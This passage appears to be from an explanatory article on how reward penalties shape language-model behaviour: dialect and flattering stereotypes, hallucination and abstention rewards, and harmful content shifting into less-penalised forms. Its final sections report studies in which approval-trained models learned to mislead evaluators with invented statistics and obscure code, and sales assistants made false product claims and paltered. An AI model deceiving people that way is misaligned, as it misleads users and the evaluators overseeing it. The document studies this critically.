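Nobody penalised implicit bias in these experiments, so its persistence doesn't show that penalties can't reduce it. Barnhart and colleagues point out that their data was unlikely to remove dialect bias completely, and they ask how anyone could collect examples of something the text leaves out. Qureshi and colleagues did penalise unequal associations, by generating matched questions instead of collecting offensive answers. Those associations weakened, so the target of a penalty seems to matter more than its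 strength.

### Models tested in 2026

Language models still show dialect bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements about housing, using four varieties of English. All ten chose more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than for speakers of standard American English. The models treated Nigerian Pidgin speakers worst overall, and they applied different stereotypes to each dialect's speakers. This extends Hofmann and colleagues' finding to a group that earlier studies had ignored, but it doesn't show which stage of training causes the bias.

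The size of the bias depends on how researchers test for it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning and found more bias when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. A model that ranks job applicants against one another could therefore show more bias than a test with one applicant at a time would predict. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared seven types of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste and region, and also concluded that stereotyping varies with the task.

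There are also signs of progress in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which uses questions that hint at a person's group through typical characteristics without naming it. Several open models still gave stereotypical answers, with bias scores of 0.23 for Mistral-7B and 0.39 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, where 0 is neutral. When the hints left the answer open, closed models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, often picked someone instead of declining to answer, but their choices followed stereotypes less than those of the open models. Their developers don't publish the full training methods, so it is unclear whether penalties, better data or something else made the difference.

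*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some implicit biases shrink when a model reasons before it answers. This would fit Sun and colleagues' explanation if the reasoning brings up the social group and so makes the safety training relevant. Reasoning may therefore help, but it is not a general cure because it does not reduce every implicit bias.

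### Flattering stereotypes

Penalties can also miss open bias that sounds like praise. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They looked for words significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of white people or men.

In descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Black women often had "strength" and "resilience". Asian women were "petite" and "delicate", with "almond-shaped" eyes, Latina women were "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and White people had blue eyes and freckles. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average sentiment was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4, and none of the words that distinguished the groups was negative.

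Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with ones that people had written for the same prompts. Using existing lists of stereotypical words, they found more stereotypes in the models' descriptions. The people used a wider range of these words, including hostile ones, while the models used only words that sounded positive or neutral, and never "criminal", "lazy" or "violent". The word lists are a crude measure, however. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes for white people than for Black people, because it called so many white people "tall" and "athletic".

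One would expect this from a penalty on insults. Cheng and colleagues note that the closest criterion in OpenAI's published instructions for labellers was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class", and calling someone resilient does not meet that criterion. A penalty on denigration alone would therefore make flattering stereotypes more common, as with the veiled insults in the earlier example.

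But the study had no base models for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. Ethnic stereotypes in society have become less negative over time, so the models may simply reflect more recent writing. Some of the words do look like deliberate corrections. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people.

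Compliments can do harm too. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that praising resilience also makes the hardships behind it seem normal.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in five later open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. "Resilience" again marked descriptions of Black people, "heritage" was common for most non-white groups, and "faith" was common for Middle Eastern people. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest models, used the most words that set groups apart, and OLMo-2-7B used the fewest. Some models switched to Spanish when describing themselves as Hispanic, although the prompts were in English.

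The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Stereotypes were less common when the prompt gave a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or presented the person's details as answers in an interview. Sun and colleagues instead reduced bias by making race more prominent, but they measured links to guilt and weapons, which safety training discourages once the subject is clearly race. Nothing similar seems to discourage describing someone as "resilient", so naming the group can bring out that flattering stereotype.

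A developer could extend the penalty to words like "resilient", but would face the same difficulty as with the doctors. A story about a resilient Black woman may be accurate and well written. The bias is that, across many stories, the model describes Black women as resilient more often than it does white men, so penalising the word would also suppress good descriptions.

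## Do penalties on false statements make answers more truthful?

A penalty can target a false statement directly because the statement appears in a single answer, whereas many biases are visible only across many answers. Such penalties make a model more truthful if abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", is penalised less than an error. If both are penalised equally, the model learns to guess. Even a well-designed penalty mostly turns errors into abstentions, because it adds no facts to the model. It also depends on a checker that can correctly identify false statements and on the model's ability to distinguish which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

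### The threshold for answering

The calculation for false refusals also works here, with the risk of error in place of the risk of harm. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −c and an abstention 0, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
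|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

A penalty doesn't change this if it also falls on abstentions. When wrong answers and abstentions both get −1, a guess earns 2p − 1 on average, which is above −1 whenever p is above 0. The incentive therefore depends on the gap between an error and an abstention. If an abstention earns a, answering pays only if

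p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 25% for an abstention reward of −0.5, 50% for 0 and 75% for +0.5.

In reinforcement learning, the baseline applies this rule automatically. Suppose a model samples eight replies to a question, and one is right (reward +1), five are wrong (−1) and two are abstentions (0). The average reward, which is the baseline, is −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely. If five are right and one is wrong, the average is +0.5 and abstentions become less likely.

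### Why models keep guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) and that the way tests are scored then makes them persist.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing valid text with the task of sorting texts into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting. It counts a text as valid if the text's probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. On a test made up half of valid texts and half of randomly chosen errors, they prove that, roughly,

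error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact bound subtracts two terms. Both are small if wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The sorter's cutoff is 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. The exact bound then implies that the model is wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it names a date, which matches the actual error rate of 364 in 365.

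For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Hallucination isn't inevitable, though, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

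Post-training removes many errors, including popular misconceptions, as InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA suggest. According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined counted only correct answers and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a model that guesses when unsure has an advantage over one that abstains. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also describes tests based on accuracy as a likely key contributor to the problem.

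Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, for example that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, they tested this on four of the strongest models at the time, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tested a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores for questions without a stated rule, and rounding may shift them by about a point.

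| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Single answer | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| | Consistency check | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | Single answer | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| | Consistency check | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | Single answer | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| | Consistency check | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single answer | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| | Consistency check | 34 | 20 | 46 |

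The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty the team tried, from 0 to 9.

### Is the scoring to blame?

The experiment shows which method a developer would prefer under each scoring rule. Changing popular benchmarks could plausibly lead developers to build more truthful models, but nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to test.

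The same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 3 or 9, guessing was no longer worthwhile, yet without the consistency check all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Their confidence was evidently too high, and stating the penalty clearly didn't correct it. Years of training and selection for accuracy may have caused this overconfidence, but the experiment can't show that.

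In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models, each a standard model and a related one that reasons at length, and found far more hallucinations in the reasoning models. They blame reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. When correct answers are rare, such training gets a noisy signal and has to keep the output varied to find them. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, since four of the six reasoning models had only imitated the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The two explanations are compatible, since Li and Ng analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

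A more practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues admit, is that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a model can give a hedged answer instead of abstaining. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be. No single penalty suits every question, so whoever sets the penalty has to decide how much worse an error is than no answer.

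### Letting abstention escape the penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of abstention rewards by using GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. An abstention earned −1 in one version of the training and 0 in the other. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the correct answers. The table gives percentages for test questions with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

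| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| | Correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| | Abstention earns −1 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| | Abstention earns 0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Yes | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | Correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| | Abstention earns −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | Abstention earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

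Both versions of the reinforcement learning penalised false answers equally. But the version that also penalised abstention raised the error rate from 44.5% to 57.2% when the model had no documents. The model stopped abstaining, and most of its new guesses were wrong.

When the model was not penalised for abstaining, its error rate fell to 16.3%. Its share of right answers also fell slightly, so this version was more truthful only because it abstained more often. When the model had documents to read, it also gave more right answers, presumably because it learned to use the documents better.

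The model abstained selectively. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. A model that had instead learned to abstain by imitation, from questions labelled "I don't know", abstained on 91.3% of these problems.

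Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These are the results with documents, next to the threshold that each reward implies.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced errors by another 3.6 points, but also reduced right answers by another 6.1 points.

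Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but the best reward depends on how harmful errors are. They measure truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which scores errors and abstentions exactly as the neutral reward does. By this measure, the neutral reward scores 37.2, the positive reward (+0.5) 34.7 and the negative reward (−0.5) 30.8. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the positive reward would score highest with 3.1, followed by the neutral one with −1.6 and the negative one with −23.0.

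### Telling errors from knowledge

A threshold helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In an invented example, models A and B would each get 61 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them. Model A has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 10% chance on the other 40, and its confidence matches those chances. Model B is 61% confident about every answer.

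| Penalty | Threshold | Model A: right / wrong / abstained | Model B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 57 / 3 / 40 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 57 / 3 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

A moderate penalty removes nearly all of model A's errors. Model B keeps guessing until the threshold passes 61%, then stops answering altogether, so no penalty can make it abstain only on the questions it would get wrong.

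*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found something close to both patterns. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for choosing "I don't know". The rows without a reward show the models before training, with "I don't know" as an option.

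| Model | Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | None | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen | None | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
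| | 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. It answered nearly every question when the threshold was below that figure and few or none when it was above. Qwen's answer rate fell more gradually as the threshold rose, so its confidence probably contained more information about its errors.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without severely lowering accuracy. But when Qwen was trained with a reward of +0.3, its shares of wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points. No trained version of Qwen beat the untrained model on the measure that Wei and colleagues use, right answers minus wrong ones. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Multiple-choice questions also make abstention look worse, because a blind guess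 among four options is right a quarter of the time.

A model's probabilities may be a better guide to its errors before post-training than after. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. The wrong rewards can therefore make these probabilities less reliable, and a penalty on errors depends on them.

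### Confident errors and missing abstentions

Li and Ng point out that a model which always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change, because all the advantages are zero however heavy the penalty. The most confident errors are therefore the hardest to correct with penalties, and they are probably the ones users are most likely to believe.

Training also can't reinforce abstentions that the model never samples. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training, despite a prompt to answer only if certain. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, the rate was zero. Right answers rose from 46% to 66% and errors fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at the problems.

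To get some abstentions into the samples, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, the model couldn't learn from them which questions it was likely to get wrong. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues correctly report that this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but their comparison is with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, errors fell by 8 points and accuracy fell by 31.

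Li and Ng's remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the final answer. A language model compares each sentence of the reasoning with given evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Different lines of reasoning can then receive different rewards even if all the final answers are wrong. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better performance in mathematics, but the method needs suitable evidence for every training question.

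### Long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and no answer key lists every true claim it could include. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore used an automatic checker called VeriScore. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, looks for evidence through Google and judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The team cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning.

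If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The three parts reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. A false claim raises T but not F, which lowers the answer's reward relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, even though the claim has no negative reward of its own.

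Precision has its own version of the answer threshold. Under the first term alone, adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the expected reward only if

p > F / (T + 1)

which is roughly the precision the answer already has. If 36 of 39 claims have support, the model should leave out any further claim with less than a 90% chance. The more accurate an answer is, the safer each addition has to be, and the safest claims are often general ones. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of Chen and colleagues' model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

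The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Rewards | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
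| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

By the checker's count, the model with rewards for precision and detail was the best at λ = 0.01. Yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons, and Chen and colleagues found that the new model's answers were padded with true but less pertinent statements. The detail reward may not explain all of the drop from 43.5% to 36.9%. At that weight, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

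Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance gave the best balance. Precision rose by 23.1 points over the original model, and GPT-4o rated the new answers better 54.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the model's own most precise answers, before reinforcement learning, raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, almost half of the total gain. The rewards added the remaining 12 points.

An average answer still contained about 11 unsupported claims. Some of these may be true, since a claim can lack support because the search found nothing useful. This kind of reward may therefore push a model towards well-documented claims as well as true ones. Chen and colleagues checked claims with different models in training and testing, but both checks followed the VeriScore procedure. No people verified the results because that would have cost too much.

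### Scores on AA-Omniscience

Few popular benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers, but AA-Omniscience does. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The best models scored only slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the test in November 2025.

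Scores have since risen quickly. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured by then, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis released the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It leaves out the questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures suggest that two of these models reached their high scores in very different ways.

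| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, so it would rank first on a conventional benchmark. But Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score because it rarely gives a wrong answer.

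Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. This figure can mislead on its own. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions. In the October edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

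The rise in scores doesn't show that penalties on false answers work, because the developers don't publish their full training rewards. Larger models may just know more, and GPT-5.5's 57% shows how well a model could do on knowledge alone. But Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate must come mainly from abstaining, since it has fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1. The value of abstaining depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

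## When does harmful content move into forms that are penalised less?

Harmful content tends to move into a less-penalised form when the scorer misses that form, the model was already fairly likely to produce it, and no acceptable reply gets a higher reward. Training on approval has made wrong answers more convincing in this way. In several experiments, though, penalising one harmful form also reduced others.

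### Rescaling and substitution

In the hostile-prompt example, a penalty on overt insults raised veiled insults from 15% to 69.9% of replies. This increase was only rescaling. The shares of all replies must add up to 100%, so when the share of overt insults fell, the shares of all unpenalised replies grew by the same factor.

Substitution is a rise beyond that. The harmful form then gains on acceptable replies as well as replacing the penalised ones. The formula for the best policy under a KL term gives a test for it. Dividing the formula for a veiled insult by the formula for a civil reply cancels Z, which leaves

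π\*(veiled) / π\*(civil) = [μ(veiled) / μ(civil)] × e^((r(veiled) − r(civil))/β)

The reward for overt insults doesn't appear in this equation, so at the optimum the ratio of veiled to civil replies can change only if their rewards differ.

Suppose the scorer gives veiled insults +0.5 because they are witty and engaging, while civil replies still get 0. With β = 0.5, the ratio of veiled insults to civil replies grows by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7, from 3 to about 8.2.

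| Reply | Before | Rescaling only | Veiled insults earn +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt insult | 80% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Veiled insult | 15% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| Civil | 5% | 23.3% | 10.6% |

Veiled insults gain 71 points, about 55 from rescaling and 16 from substitution. Civil replies have still doubled since the start of training, so a developer who tracks only overt insults and civil replies would see both improve.

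A researcher can apply the test to a real model by measuring the ratio before and after training and calculating β × log(ratio after / ratio before). If training has reached the optimum, the result is the difference in reward. In this example, it is 0.5 × log(8.2/3), or 0.5.

The ratio of veiled insults to acceptable replies has to be compared separately for each prompt. Suppose half of the test prompts are like the ordinary prompt from the earlier example and half are like the hostile one. With rescaling alone, veiled insults rise from 10% to 37.7% of all replies, and acceptable replies rise from 45% to 58.8%. The pooled ratio nearly triples, although the ratio for each prompt hasn't changed.

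A higher ratio also doesn't prove that the scorer gives the harmful form a higher reward, because training may not have reached the optimum. In the earlier calculation with six updates, the squeezing effect alone raised the ratio of veiled to civil replies from 3 to about 22, although both had a reward of 0. Someone who assumed that training had reached the optimum would wrongly conclude that the reward for veiled insults was about 1 point higher. Likelihood displacement could cause the same mistake.

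### What decides the outcome

The formula's result depends on which harmful replies the detector misses, how likely those replies were initially, what other rewards they receive, how good the acceptable alternatives are, and the size of β. The next table varies these factors in the hostile example. Unless a row lists another value, β is 0.5, overt insults get a reward of −2 and the other replies get 0.

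| Case | Overt | Veiled | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses all veiled insults | 6.8% | 69.9% | 23.3% |
| Detector catches half of them | 10.4% | 54.2% | 35.5% |
| Veiled insults start at 5%, civil replies at 15% | 6.8% | 23.3% | 69.9% |
| Veiled insults earn +0.5 | 3.1% | 86.3% | 10.6% |
| Veiled insults earn +0.5, β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Veiled insults earn +0.5, civil replies +1 | 1.9% | 51.5% | 46.7% |
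| Veiled insults earn +0.5, civil replies +1, β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

A detector that catches half of the veiled insults has a limited effect, because the insults it misses still outnumber the civil replies. Swapping the starting probabilities of veiled insults and civil replies has a larger effect, even with the same detector.

A low β magnifies differences in reward, whether or not the scorer got them right. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly eliminates civil replies if veiled insults score slightly higher, and nearly eliminates veiled insults if civil replies score higher.

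The last two rows depend on the model having a civil reply that deserves the +1, which it usually has when the prompt is hostile. For a factual question, the acceptable replies are the right answer and an abstention, but the model may not know the answer and raters may not like abstentions. A confident wrong answer that nobody can easily check may then receive the highest reward.

### Wrong answers that convince people

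Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training. They rewarded models for answers that people would probably approve of, then measured whether the answers became more accurate or only more convincing. In the main experiments, they did not penalise falsehood itself.

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, had to choose one and argue for it. The team trained two versions with PPO. One used a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The other used a reward model trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages.

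The second task was programming, with a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the students who later judged the programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another.

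Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 problems for each task without knowing which model had written them, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
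|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy hardly changed. By the ratio test, this is substitution. Among wrong answers, the convincing ones became 1.5 to 1.6 times as common, but right answers became barely more common. Rescaling alone would have increased both by the same factor. The estimate is rough, since the acceptance rates come only from problems that both models got wrong.

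The trained models misled people in ways that fit their rewards. In the reading task, the original model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which exposed its errors. The trained model argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on writing tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program failed almost three quarters of the full set of tests.

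Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most evaluators made more errors when judging output from the trained models, including nine of the ten programmers, although the statistical evidence for the programming task is borderline with so few people (p = 0.049).

However, the conditions favoured persuasion. Reading 5,000 tokens normally takes about a quarter of an hour, so evaluators given three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before the training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with other skills might do better or worse, and that feedback more detailed than "right" or "wrong" might be harder to exploit.

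It is also unclear how well the reading model could have found the right answer. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the two options as the model's input. If the model never saw the passage, arguing better was almost the only way it could get more reward. But the paper also describes arguments that quote the passage selectively, so the summary may be incomplete.

A control experiment shows that rewarding approval caused the models to mislead evaluators more. The models were trained again with a reward only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Relative to the average reward, this penalises wrong answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators were misled far less than after training on approval. The study is therefore good evidence against rewarding output that looks right, but it is no evidence that accurately penalising errors makes them more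 deceptive.

### Sales talk

A customer who asks a sales assistant about a product has even less chance to check the answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models acting as sales assistants. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth.

The trained models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated a customer who chose among three products with the help of the model being trained. The simulated customer indicated which of two conversations it preferred before finding out whether the purchase was any good. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, the training rewarded approval and didn't explicitly penalise falsehood.

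In the new study, the customer wanted a feature such as an 8K screen, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, across 3,600 scenarios.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
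| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Llama 3's honest answers fell from 61.9% to 25.8% when the product lacked the feature. False claims went from about a fifth as common as honest answers to 2.6 times as common, so the reward evidently favoured them strongly.

This is a cruder failure than the move from overt to veiled insults. The assistant told plain falsehoods much more often instead of replacing them with subtler ones. The customer couldn't detect them and liked what the assistant promised.

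Subtler forms grew as well. Liang and colleagues had a language model label four of them:

- paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements
- unverified claims
- weasel words, such as "many experts say"
- empty rhetoric

In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8. After training, paltering had the strongest link with bad purchases. On a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before. These figures come from a regression, so they don't prove that paltering caused the bad purchases.

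Liang and colleagues argue that the models still knew the truth and had stopped reporting it. To test this, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

which is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly) and 1 if the two are unrelated. This index rose by 0.285 after training. The result supports their argument, provided that a multiple-choice probability is a fair measure of what a model believes.

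The labels for the four subtler forms are less reliable. When people labelled the same texts, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model matched the majority of human labels 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority label is a weak standard when agreement is this low. The figures for false claims are more reliable because the researchers knew whether each product had the feature.

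The effects were also much smaller elsewhere. The four forms rose by 8 to 10 points in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. The shopping figures come from training for a situation in which flattering falsehoods are rewarded, so they probably overstate what the same training does in general.

The earlier study, *RLHS*, also tested a remedy. The simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation, so a false promise no longer earned a good rating. The team then had 200 people shop with the help of models trained with and without this change.

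| Result | Judged immediately | Judged after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

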